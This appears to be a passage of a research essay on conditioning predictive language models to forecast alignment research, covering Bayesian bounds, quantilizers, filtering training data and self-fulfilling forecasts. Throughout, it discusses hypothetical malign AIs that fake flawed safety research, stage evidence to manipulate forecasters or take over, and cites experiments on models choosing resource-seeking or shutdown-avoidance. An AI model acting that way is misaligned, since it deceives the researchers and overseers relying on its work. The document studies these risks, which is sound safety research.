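Not every label helps. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topics did not. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at inferring hidden properties from short texts. That would be a serious problem for the proposal, which relies on the model inferring an unseen world from a few documents.

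### Shortcuts, fiction and recognised prompts

One reader of Jermyn's first post doubted that a model would simulate a world at all, noting that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. The reader also asked how detailed the simulation would be, from whole economies down to molecules, and what date it would start from.

Hubinger and colleagues reply to a related doubt, that a language model might represent only the author of a text. They expect a capable model to represent the author's surroundings as well, in detail nearby and more roughly further away, because what people write depends on their surroundings. This makes some kind of world model plausible without requiring a simulation of 2,000 years. But the shortcut objection still applies to the textbook. AlphaFold could learn its shortcut from many proteins whose shapes were already known. There are no finished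 solutions to alignment to learn from, so a model that skips the research may have learned only what such a textbook would look like.

A predictive model given only the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could produce fiction, because the title would suit an April Fools' joke as well as a serious book. Hubinger and colleagues would add observations that a joke is unlikely to produce, such as the book still being online on other days, detailed technical reviews, and cryptographically signed endorsements. They expect this to solve the problem eventually, but the model they tested on newspaper articles was not yet good at using such clues. It treated a report of snow in New York dated July as real.

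A model might also classify its input as a prompt, because its training data probably include prompts written for language models, and a set of documents about very unlikely events may look more like one of those than like news. The best prediction is then more prompt text, which is useless to the user.

Making the documents indistinguishable from real ones is hard, because some details are easier to check than to fake. For example, people in a real future might have factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but a forger today can't supply them. The user could leave such details out, but their absence might look suspicious.

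Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about a model that identifies its input as a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the documents were real. They are unsure whether training would produce this behaviour. They also note that developers have to deal with the problem anyway, because nobody wants a product that responds to a question by adding more text to it. Developers have largely done so by training models to be assistants, but models trained this way may no longer make this kind of prediction.

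### Whether an assistant still forecasts

Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leaves the predictor in place and only conditions it, for example on "the following text is helpful". They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Training starts from a predictor, and with the usual KL penalty the ideal result is a Bayesian update of that predictor, which supports the hypothesis.

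One argument against this hypothesis is that a model that only has to be helpful no longer needs everything it used for predicting the world. Training might remove what it doesn't need and keep the part that pursues goals, which the model previously used only to predict people who have them. Even if the hypothesis is true, human feedback doesn't settle which condition the model has learned. A model conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" and one conditioned on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn equally good ratings. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training might help preserve the predictive model, but it would not remove this ambiguity.

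Van Adrichem and colleagues asked a small model for the current year in ten different ways. Before fine-tuning, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on instructions, it answered 2023 every time, but the point at which its verbs switched tense stayed about the same. This is some evidence that much of the original predictor survives fine-tuning. But it also shows that an assistant can state one thing about its situation and write as though another were true, which makes it hard to know what condition a prompt has imposed.

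Chat models fail to reproduce schoolchildren's mistakes, which is another sign that they don't simply forecast. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers moves a model even further from forecasting. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a model trained this way may just try to solve the problem.

An assistant's own best attempt may be more useful than an accurate forecast of a disappointing essay. But Jermyn's reason for trusting the textbook was that human researchers in a careful world would have written it. That reason doesn't apply to a textbook the assistant writes itself, even if the prompt describes 2,000 years of careful research.

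## Why asking for too much can make the model predict an AI agent

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain a danger in asking a predictive model for very good work. As AI systems improve, a brilliant result becomes stronger evidence that an AI produced it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

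The same change may be happening in mathematics. A few years ago, a correct proof of a famous open problem almost certainly came from a mathematician. Since OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, there has been a serious possibility that it came from a machine. As a made-up example, suppose that AI systems write one mathematics paper in 50, and that their papers are 100 times as likely as human ones to settle a famous problem. The odds that a paper settling such a problem came from a machine are then 100 to 49, a probability of about two in three. A model whose training data end in 2021 should still predict a human author, because that was the right prediction in 2021.

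Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of such guessing in GPT-3.5. They gave it the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the title, it continued with "Sophia". The model may have given the first answer because the bland article resembled machine output, or because a statement of authorship at the end of an article itself suggests a machine. The model also had training beyond prediction, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

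An AI author could be a problem if it is malign. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* (2022), the sequel to the post that introduced Alice (*Conditioning Generative Models*), describes an AI that pretends to be a human safety researcher. Its work looks excellent but contains a subtle flaw, and anyone who builds a system from it hands control to the AI. A predictive model with no harmful goals of its own could produce such a paper just by predicting what an author with harmful goals would write.

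### How an improbable request changes the odds

In the paperclip example from *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, the most likely explanation for the paperclips was a trip to a shop. But if the request is for more paperclips than all the world's shops could supply, the most likely explanation may become an AI that makes paperclips.

Lucassen and Hubinger put numbers on this problem in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Let n be the probability the model gives to a world without a malign AI, and let c be the probability that the requested condition arises in such a world. They assume that a malign AI would know what users ask for and would always make it happen. The condition then comes about without a malign AI with probability n × c, and with one with probability 1 − n. Bayes' rule gives

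P(no malign AI | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

The table shows the result when n is 0.999, so that the model starts with only a one-in-a-thousand suspicion of a malign AI.

| Chance of the condition without a malign AI (c) | Chance that the sample is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |

This can happen even if the request doesn't mention AI. The request rules out nearly every world without a malign AI but none of the worlds with one, so the few worlds with a malign AI make up a larger share of those that remain.

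The chance of a safe sample falls to a half when c is about equal to 1 − n. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor on how improbable a safe condition can be. If an observation is less probable than a malign superintelligence already existing, the user should expect the superintelligence's output. The user may misjudge where the floor is, because it depends on the model's probabilities and not the user's. Uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have built could lead the model to assign quite a high probability to such a superintelligence already existing. The model might also assign a much lower probability than the user does to an event such as a nuclear war.

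The same formula explains why anyone would consider taking the risk. Suppose a plan to solve alignment has a 1 percent chance of working. People who carry it out succeed 1 percent of the time. If they instead condition the model on the plan having worked and copy the solution, they succeed 91 percent of the time, provided that every safe sample contains a usable solution. With some algebra, forecasting beats carrying out the plan whenever

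c < 2 − 1/n

For n = 0.999, that covers every plan whose chance of success is below about 99.9 percent. If n is 0.5 or lower, forecasting is never better.

Lucassen and Hubinger also say that a request is certainly too risky if the probability c is below the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds of success by some other method. If n is 0.999, this limit is about 1 in 1,000 when the other method works half the time, and about 1 in 9,000 when it works a tenth of the time. They warn that making a request near the limit would require extraordinary confidence in these estimates.

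A malign AI could also appear during the period the model forecasts. If the model gives a 3 percent chance of this each year, n falls to 86 percent after five years and 22 percent after fifty. If an AI that appeared within five years could stage a condition that otherwise has a one-in-ten chance, adding that condition to the five-year forecast would leave a 38 percent chance of a safe sample. Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000 therefore needed a ban on machine learning to keep AI out of its history. But a ban that lasts 2,000 years is very improbable, so asking for one makes it more likely that an AI arranged it.

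Short forecasts don't avoid the problem if the user chains them together. A user could ask for five years of research, tell the model that this research exists today, and ask for five more. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* warns that if five years of research appears suddenly, a powerful AI was almost certainly involved. Hubinger and colleagues add that the model may eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictive model wrote the research. That helps little, because the model may expect that predictive model to be misaligned.

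### A bound without assumptions about motives

A more general result needs no assumption about what a malign AI would do. For any bad outcome and any condition,

P(bad | condition) = P(bad and condition) / P(condition) ≤ P(bad) / P(condition)

because the bad outcome and the condition can't occur together more often than the bad outcome occurs at all. If one output in a million is bad, a condition that holds one time in a hundred can raise the rate to at most one in 10,000. A condition that holds one time in a million gives a bound of 1, which is no guarantee at all. Lucassen and Hubinger's formula is the worst case allowed by this bound, since every world with a malign AI satisfies their condition.

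The bound is closely related to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces them with the example of a system that maximises its winnings on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. As *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people take, and picks at random from the fraction q with the highest scores instead of searching for the best action. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the average harm that the score doesn't measure can rise by at most the same factor. Taylor proved that, for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become, no other method achieves a higher average score.

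Keeping the top fiftieth of a model's essays is quantilizing with q = 0.02, so a harmful essay becomes at most fifty times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) points out that conditioning a generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, but finds little benefit in doing so, because any gain in power over the original model brings a matching loss of safety. For example, a mild request for a capable biologist might produce the work of a biologist alive today, while a more extreme request might produce the work of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, not safer than the original generative model, and thought this statistical trade-off less important than whether the training data were safe.

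Even ordinary prompts may seem to make the guarantee useless. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) treats a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the tiny probability that a person would write the prompt. If each word in a 20-word prompt has a one-in-ten chance given the words before it, q is 10⁻²⁰, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

But losing the guarantee doesn't mean the output is likely to be harmful. Most of a prompt's improbability comes from its exact wording, which a malign AI may be no more likely than anyone else to produce. If so, the wording doesn't raise the odds that a malign AI wrote it. A prompt becomes dangerous when it asks for something that people would rarely achieve but a malign AI would often arrange.

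### Whether the model looks for a cause

This argument applies only if a model infers where the text it is continuing came from. Real models do this, but unevenly. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave like a malicious author, but a model told that the year is 2058 may still write as though it were around 2030.

The reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* who doubted that a model would simulate a world also asked why Jermyn's textbook would be any safer than one requested directly if the invented history only prepares the model to write. This objection weakens both the argument that the proposal is dangerous and the argument for using it, because a model that ignores the invented history won't infer that an AI took over during it or that careful researchers wrote the textbook.

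Even a model that does infer a cause can infer a less alarming one. Given text saying that brilliant alignment research exists today, it might infer that the field is further along than it would otherwise have predicted. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such explanations could limit how strange the model's predictions become. The model might also treat the text as fiction or as a prompt. These possibilities, which Lucassen and Hubinger's formula leaves out, would make many failed requests useless rather than dangerous. Current models seem more likely to produce a story or an ordinary attempt at the task than to predict how a superintelligence would deceive.

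### Whether models expect AI authors

A model can predict a malign superintelligence without having seen text written by one, just as people can imagine one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict such AIs before any exist. The practical question is how much probability models assign to them.

Models trained only to predict text don't usually seem to write as an AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examined about 90,000 continuations from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, covering 66 stages of their initial training as well as OLMo 2's later training. It also searched the training text for statements in which an AI describes itself. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the initial text but common in the sample dialogues used later, and speaking as an AI became the default only after training on those dialogues. Even then, a model asked for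 its own diary described a typical human day, though it produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

*The Assistant Axis* found something similar in much larger models. The researchers took the internal direction associated with the assistant character from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then applied it to the versions without chat training. Those versions tended to write as helpful humans. Models seem to learn to associate the assistant with AI mostly in later training.

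Newer training data may be changing this. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models without chat training refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, compared with 90 and 3 percent for chat models. One explanation is that the models without chat training had learned from the output of AI assistants. Commenters on the post suggested two others, that a human assistant would also refuse many harmful requests and that the models' developers hadn't used unfiltered web text. The training data for Qwen2, a successor to one of the models tested, included text written by earlier Qwen models. A model trained on enough AI text, whether from the internet or from developers, should predict more of it.

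Some chat models even identify themselves as a different AI. In a survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name* (2026) found that 36 did so at least once. Kimi K2.5, for example, introduced itself as Claude when a user said "hi". According to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, about 8 percent of answers to short questions gave the wrong name, usually ChatGPT or Claude. This shows that models have learned to portray particular AI systems, but not that they would infer that an AI wrote a brilliant proof.

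Chat training may also make this inference easier. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that only models with chat training can recognise when they are reading their own output. Feeding a chat model its own earlier research might therefore give it a clue that an AI wrote the text, which an ordinary text predictor would miss.

What a model expects an AI to do also depends on its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as gaining resources or avoiding being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For two of the models, the researchers had added invented documents about AIs in similar situations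 to the training text. The last column covers questions for which they wrote no such documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had only two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50 percent. The 45 percent after ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that the model expected AIs to behave badly. Adding stories about misaligned AIs also had no effect on the other questions. The result for aligned AIs is much stronger, since documents that made up about 1 percent of the training text cut misaligned choices on the other questions from 40 to 6 percent.

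Some of this effect survived later training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary initial training chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on text about aligned AIs. But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs now did better than the ordinary one, so the effects of initial training don't carry over in a simple way.

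These results matter most for extreme requests. Lucassen and Hubinger mention that friendly AIs might also want to reach people through a forecast. If a request is so demanding that the model assigns almost no probability to human authors, the danger depends mainly on how it divides the rest between friendly and malign AIs. Tice and colleagues show that training text can change the behavior a model predicts from an AI assistant. However, they told the model that it was an AI, so they didn't test whether a very difficult request would make it predict an AI author.

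### Why an AI would stage the evidence

According to Lucassen and Hubinger, an AI that has taken over its world might spend centuries producing fake safety research because it expects people in another world to forecast its world and copy what they read. This could give it influence over a second world, and it would lose little by pretending for a thousand years.

A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* raised this worry about a history in which people ban simulations. Another participant had suggested that a powerful religion might distrust computers, but the commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over and was putting the world through "weird dances" so that someone would simulate it. Such a ban is very unlikely to arise from the world as it is today, so more of its probability may come from worlds where an AI has already taken control. The reply was that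 the model's predictions come from its training data, and that people behaving oddly might still be the better explanation. Neither side offered an estimate that would settle the question.

Jose notes that people often discuss whether they live in a simulation but seldom act on the possibility. An AI inside a model's predicted world might have better reason to act on it, especially if that world were strange enough to look as if someone had requested it.

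The assumption that the AI always stages the condition has a large effect on the result. If it does so only with probability s, the formula becomes

P(no malign AI | condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)s)

If n is 0.999 and c is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a safe sample is 9 percent when s is 1 and 91 percent when s is 1 in 100. If s is smaller than c, the request lowers the chance of a malign AI.

A commenter on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* therefore suggested choosing the condition at random from many that would work equally well, so that the AI would have to guess which one was chosen. Someone replied with an example of four mutually exclusive events, each with a one-in-eight chance of happening without a malign AI. An AI that guessed at random would stage the chosen event a quarter of the time, so asking for that event would double the odds of a malign AI. Asking only that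 one of the four happen would also double the odds, because that has a one-in-two chance without a malign AI and the AI could always arrange it. Randomising was no better in this example than making a vaguer request, although the person who replied wanted a more rigorous argument before abandoning the idea.

An AI that hasn't yet taken over might also publish flawed safety research to deceive people in its own world, and a user who reads the forecast would receive the same flawed work. The AI wouldn't need any interest in other worlds to do this, but this motive applies to fewer requests. An AI trying to gain power might fake a solution to alignment, but it would have little reason to arrange a ban on the chips it runs on.

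### How dangerous a weaker model's guess would be

A model that isn't superintelligent can't exactly reproduce a superintelligence's manipulation. Lucassen and Hubinger still assume that anyone who reads such a forecast loses immediately. This assumption is cautious for planning, but it seems too strong as a description of what a model of roughly human ability would do.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's work, and Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival. The comparison is a good reason for caution, because a plan with a hidden flaw is usually easier to write than a sound one. A model might therefore produce dangerous alignment research before it can produce useful research.

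But other people can limit the harm a human-level saboteur does by checking its work, comparing it with independent proposals and refusing to use what they don't understand. These defences should weaken as the model becomes more capable, because the ability to write proofs its readers can't follow would also help it write deceptions they can't detect.

### Whether the method helps only a world that was already safe

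Hubinger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own proposal. Forecasting the future is safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it and dangerous if they are likely to, so the method fails most often when people most need it. Suppose a malign AI will take over within ten years in 80 percent of possible futures. Someone who asks an accurate model for research from ten years ahead then has at least an 80 percent chance of getting work from a world that such an AI controls.

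The objection is strongest for a plain forecast of the distant future, but a forecast that stops before the danger arrives can still help. If malign AI is unlikely for the next five years but likely after that, people could read the next five years of research today and use it while there is still time. In Lucassen and Hubinger's comparison, a forecast can also help when a plan would probably fail in reality, as long as the model assigns a low probability to a malign AI already existing. To reduce the overall danger, the user needs to find a condition that makes good human research more likely without making a malign AI the best explanation for it.

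Some requests may have no such condition. Hubinger and colleagues think careful conditioning might safely get a model to do anything that some conceivable group of humans could do. A request for something beyond the abilities of any conceivable human society would essentially guarantee that the model predicts an AI.

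## Ways to keep the predicted author human or harmless

The most direct way to stop a model from predicting an AI author is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely to exist. Jermyn's ban on exporting chip designs is one example. Hubinger and colleagues suggest others, including a disaster that destroys chip factories, a huge solar flare, a long slump in AI research, and a nuclear war that leaves some safety researchers alive to continue their work. Even an undesirable event can serve as the condition, as long as the model assigns it a fairly high probability and predicts that it would slow AI progress a lot.

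This remedy can't remove an AI that already exists, so the condition still has to be much more probable than a malign AI that could fake it. For example, the model might assign a 1-in-1,000 chance that such an AI exists today. If the user then conditions on a war that the model considers 1-in-50 likely, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of being safe by Lucassen and Hubinger's formula. The user can check the war's probability by asking the model for it first. Hubinger and colleagues expect this check to work for future events, but they think it could be much harder for an invented version of the present.

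The user can also accept that the predicted world contains AIs and write a prompt that makes those AIs more likely to be aligned. For example, the prompt could include news that every major laboratory has switched to a safer way of building AI. But anyone who knew of a safe method could just use it instead. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a prompt can include things that may never happen in reality, such as close cooperation between laboratories and much more thorough testing.

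A prompt can also report that some alignment technique worked, without explaining how. If the model is unsure about the technique, the report should make it more confident. If the model is already sure that the technique fails, the report is evidence that someone is mistaken or lying, so picking a bad technique makes deception more likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this remedy mainly as a backstop, in case the model predicts an AI despite other precautions. Changing the training text may work better. Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AIs, which greatly reduced the misaligned choices their model made as an AI.

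### Training only on older text

A model whose training data end before powerful AI was plausible should assign a low probability to such an AI already existing. The drawbacks are that the developer has to discard all newer data, and the user can ask only about the years between the end of the data and the present, not about the future.

Several groups have built models like this, mostly to study history or test forecasting. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares these and other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

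| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Some of the gap comes from the tests and the scans rather than from the age of the text. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with talkie's design on modern web pages. It did better than talkie, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine scans of old books, which contain errors, achieved only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the scans raised this to 70 percent.

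The old-text models also provide rare evidence of how far a model can go beyond its data. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That is impressive for a model trained on text from before digital computers, but it is far simpler than research on how to align AI.

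A developer who wants to avoid AI authors can use text up to about 2020 instead of stopping at 1930. That text includes much of the early work on alignment and very little writing by AIs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists twelve models with cut-off years from 2011 to 2022, but they are only as large as the smallest GPT-2. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest of the models with yearly cut-offs between 2000 and 2024 has 4 billion parameters. All of these are far smaller than the models that now do original mathematics.

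Later facts also leak into the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could describe the laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president from 1933, and the full version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a publication that began before 1913, because the library's records gave only the year of the first volume. Such leaks are uncommon. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie about historical events, it gave correct information about 53 percent of those before its cut-off and 0.9 percent of those after it. But even a few leaked articles about chatbots could still matter for this remedy, because they would reveal that advanced AI exists.

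Even perfect filtering would leave one clue, because a model might take its own existence into account, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. If it recognises itself as a large neural network, it can infer that its world has advanced AI, whatever the date on its last document.

Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events would be cheaper but, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also warns, unreliable.

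### Removing text that AIs wrote

A developer could instead keep recent text, including text about AIs, and delete only what AIs wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope the model would then learn to treat its "camera" as one that never records AI output, and so always predict a human author.

The filter would have to catch almost every AI-written document, because even one that gets through contradicts the rule the model is supposed to learn. If AIs wrote 100 million documents and the filter caught 99.9 percent of them, 100,000 would remain. Authorship is much harder to check than dates, and the old-text projects could not filter perfectly even by date.

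AI writing can also get back into training when a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold conversations with it for further training. After the grading stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote its answers in the style of a list-based web article. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers made of words from an old source passage and common words such as "the", but a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

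Hubinger and colleagues think the most serious objection to filtering for human authorship may be that a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants. Their text would pass any such filter.

### Accepting only proofs that a computer can check

All these remedies try to control who the predicted author is. The author may not matter if the output has to be a proof that a program can check, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a malign AI wrote it.

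In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were doubtful about using formal verification as a safeguard because people don't know how to formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI, checking programs can have flaws, and a proof might still manipulate a person who reads it. The first objection is now weaker for mathematics, since nearly half of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with machine-checkable proofs.

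Checking proofs by computer gives less protection in alignment research, where the difficulty is often deciding what to prove. A computer can confirm that a system meets a written definition of "safe", but not that the definition covers everything people care about. If a malign author writes both the definition and the proof, the proof can be valid and the system still dangerous.

A user could write the theorem first, have a program check the proof, and see only whether it is valid. Unless the checker has flaws, a malign author would then have very little influence over anyone. But researchers would lose most of what makes a proof useful to them, since they usually want to know why a theorem is true and what to try next.

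### Many short requests in place of a long chain

A short forecast leaves less time for a malign AI to appear, so a user could divide a large problem into parts and request a short forecast for each. But small risks add up. If each forecast independently has probability p of coming from a malign AI, the probability of at least one such forecast among N is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each forecast has a probability p of 1 in 1,000 of being malign, the chance of reading at least one malign forecast is about 5 percent after 50 forecasts and 63 percent after 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 1/p forecasts, after which the user should expect to have read one malign forecast.

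However, the risks may not be independent. The model might predict with near certainty whether malign AIs will exist, even if the user is unsure. Then either every forecast is safe or none is, and asking a thousand times is no riskier than asking once. The formula applies if the model gives both possibilities some probability and each sample picks between them independently.

The user could also request the same forecast several times and take the majority answer. If three independent samples each have a 1 percent chance of being malign, the chance that at least two are is about 0.03 percent. Voting only works if one malign answer can't do damage by itself. Hubinger and colleagues give an example of one that could, in which a predicted AI tries to hack the computer the model runs on. Voting also works much better for questions with short answers than for research papers, because it is hard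 to tell whether papers agree.

The parts of the problem also have to be independent, because a user can't safely feed the results of one forecast into the next. Suppose a user obtains a year of predicted research and then gives it to the model as work that exists today. The research was quite likely to appear within a year but very unlikely to appear overnight. Say the model assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance to its appearing overnight in a world without a malign AI, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that a malign AI already exists and could publish the research at any time. The two explanations are then about equally likely. If the user repeats the step and the second batch is just as improbable, the malign AI becomes about a thousand times as likely as the innocent explanation.

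Each step makes the innocent explanation less likely, while the probability that an AI was there all along stays the same. The user could avoid this by dating the first batch a year ahead and asking what researchers will write the year after, but that is a two-year forecast, and a malign AI could appear during those two years.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues place the limit of what a user can safely request on a range of human ability. The range runs from what a median human would do to what the best conceivable person or group of people could do, which they call "max human". They suggest that, without precautions, requests may become unsafe as soon as they go beyond the median level, because an AI begins to look like a plausible author. The remedies so far are attempts to raise the limit towards max human.

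They concede that remedies of this kind cannot yield a result beyond what any conceivable human society could produce, so a user who wants one needs a different method.

Within the range, they advise never asking for more than the model can do. If a model can write at the level of a good graduate student, asking it for a complete solution to alignment makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. To find the right level, the user could list conditions from most to least probable, compare the results for each in turn, and stop when they no longer improve. This requires a way to measure quality. In the tests of expert roles, naming an expert in the prompt barely raised the chat models' accuracy or even lowered it, so a user following this procedure to get accurate answers would often stop at the plain question.

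The user could also start with an easier question, such as how to condition a predictive model safely. People are more likely to make progress on that than to solve all of alignment, so a human author is more plausible. The model might predict that researchers found no safe way to do it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a careful laboratory could use up its lead building a predictive model and learn this only at the end.

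### Predictions that change what they predict

Even if the precautions work and every AI in the predicted world is harmless, some of these AIs may be predictive models, and people will act on their forecasts. Those forecasts can then influence the outcomes they predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who has to forecast his own team's World Cup match. He can be sure of being right by predicting a loss and then playing badly.

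A predictive model can't act on the world directly, but its forecasts can change what people do. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a fall in share prices, which leads its users to sell and the price to fall. A forecast of a rise might have come true in the same way. If the model selects forecasts that will be accurate once people have read them, it can end up selecting between futures, with an incentive to favour the most predictable ones. Hubinger and colleagues note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Readers would refuse to act on a forecast that looked terrible, but this only shifts the incentive towards predictable futures that look good to them.

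Training on past text doesn't settle whether a model will consider how its own forecasts influence events. None of its forecasts influenced that text, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for considering their influence.

One proposed remedy is to condition the model on nobody reading its forecast. But it would be strange for people to ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model might predict that a malign AI controls them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest a random draw, an idea related to Armstrong and O'Rorke's "counterfactual oracle". People commit in advance to leaving the output unread if, say, a quantum device produces a particular number out of 1,000. The user then conditions on that number having come up.

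The draw helps because a malign AI can't influence a truly random number. The number has a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming up whether or not such an AI exists, so learning that it came up leaves the odds of a malign AI unchanged. An ordinary condition with the same probability could raise those odds a thousandfold if such an AI could make it happen.

However, the user can only condition on observing the number, and the model might attribute it to an AI hacking the device. People in the predicted world might also notice that the draw came out exactly as someone asking for a forecast would want, suspect they are in a simulation, and behave differently. The draw also applies only to one model's output, so other predictive models might predict what this one would have written, and people might act on those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user probably needs to condition on a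 world with no powerful AIs at all, which is less likely than a world with no malign ones.

Heitzig (2026) raises a simpler objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. If a forecast is conditioned on nobody reading it, reading it makes the condition false, so the forecast describes the wrong world. This is a serious problem when forecasting tomorrow's share price, but it matters much less when the goal is a safety paper, because a good argument remains good even if it was written in a world where nobody read the forecast.

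Heitzig's alternative lets people read the answer but uses a fixed rule to determine it, so the model can't choose between answers. In one example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. Forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would both be accurate, because investors would stay away after the first and invest after the second. Heitzig's rule gives a range instead. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the value reached by repeatedly working out how people would react to a forecast and updating it accordingly. If the chance with no forecast is 30 percent and the updates lead down to 10 percent, the answer is "10 to 30 percent".

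This range leaves out 90 percent, a prediction that would also have come true. Heitzig offers a version that includes every such value, but here it would have to cover at least 10 to 90 percent, which is hardly useful to the founder. The method extends to quantities other than probabilities, but it is unclear what would correspond to a range for a research paper.

### Asking what is true instead of what someone would write

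In all these proposals, the user can condition on a paper that claims to solve alignment but not on the paper being right. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, and colleagues want to change this with Scientist AI, a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. They proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to train it.

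Before training, a program rewrites the data to clearly separate facts from records of what people said. It presents measurements, proved theorems and the results of running code as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that someone made a statement, with the source and date where available. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the data record only that its author wrote this.

The model then learns to explain the records. When it predicts that someone called the Earth flat, it must also estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explains that even many such claims should not convince the model, because a group of people with a false belief explains them better and fits everything else in the data. After training, the user can put a statement in the form reserved for facts and receive a probability that it is true, instead of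 a guess at what someone would say.

This would help with a malign author. An ordinary model asked for a solution to alignment might write a deceptive paper, whereas Scientist AI would treat that paper as a claim and estimate whether its method works. Someone or something still has to write the paper, though. Bengio and colleagues include a component that proposes explanations, and they leave any further creative work to separate programs that people can inspect and the predictor can check.

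The design also addresses self-fulfilling forecasts. Training uses a fixed set of data, and nobody may reward or select a model for what happens after people read its answers. The model can still forecast the effects of an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The model estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, then a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to serious harm, so the system gives no answer. When each of several forecasts would come true if released, Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding program choose by explicit, audited rules. Heitzig suggests using the range to avoid choosing.

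Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

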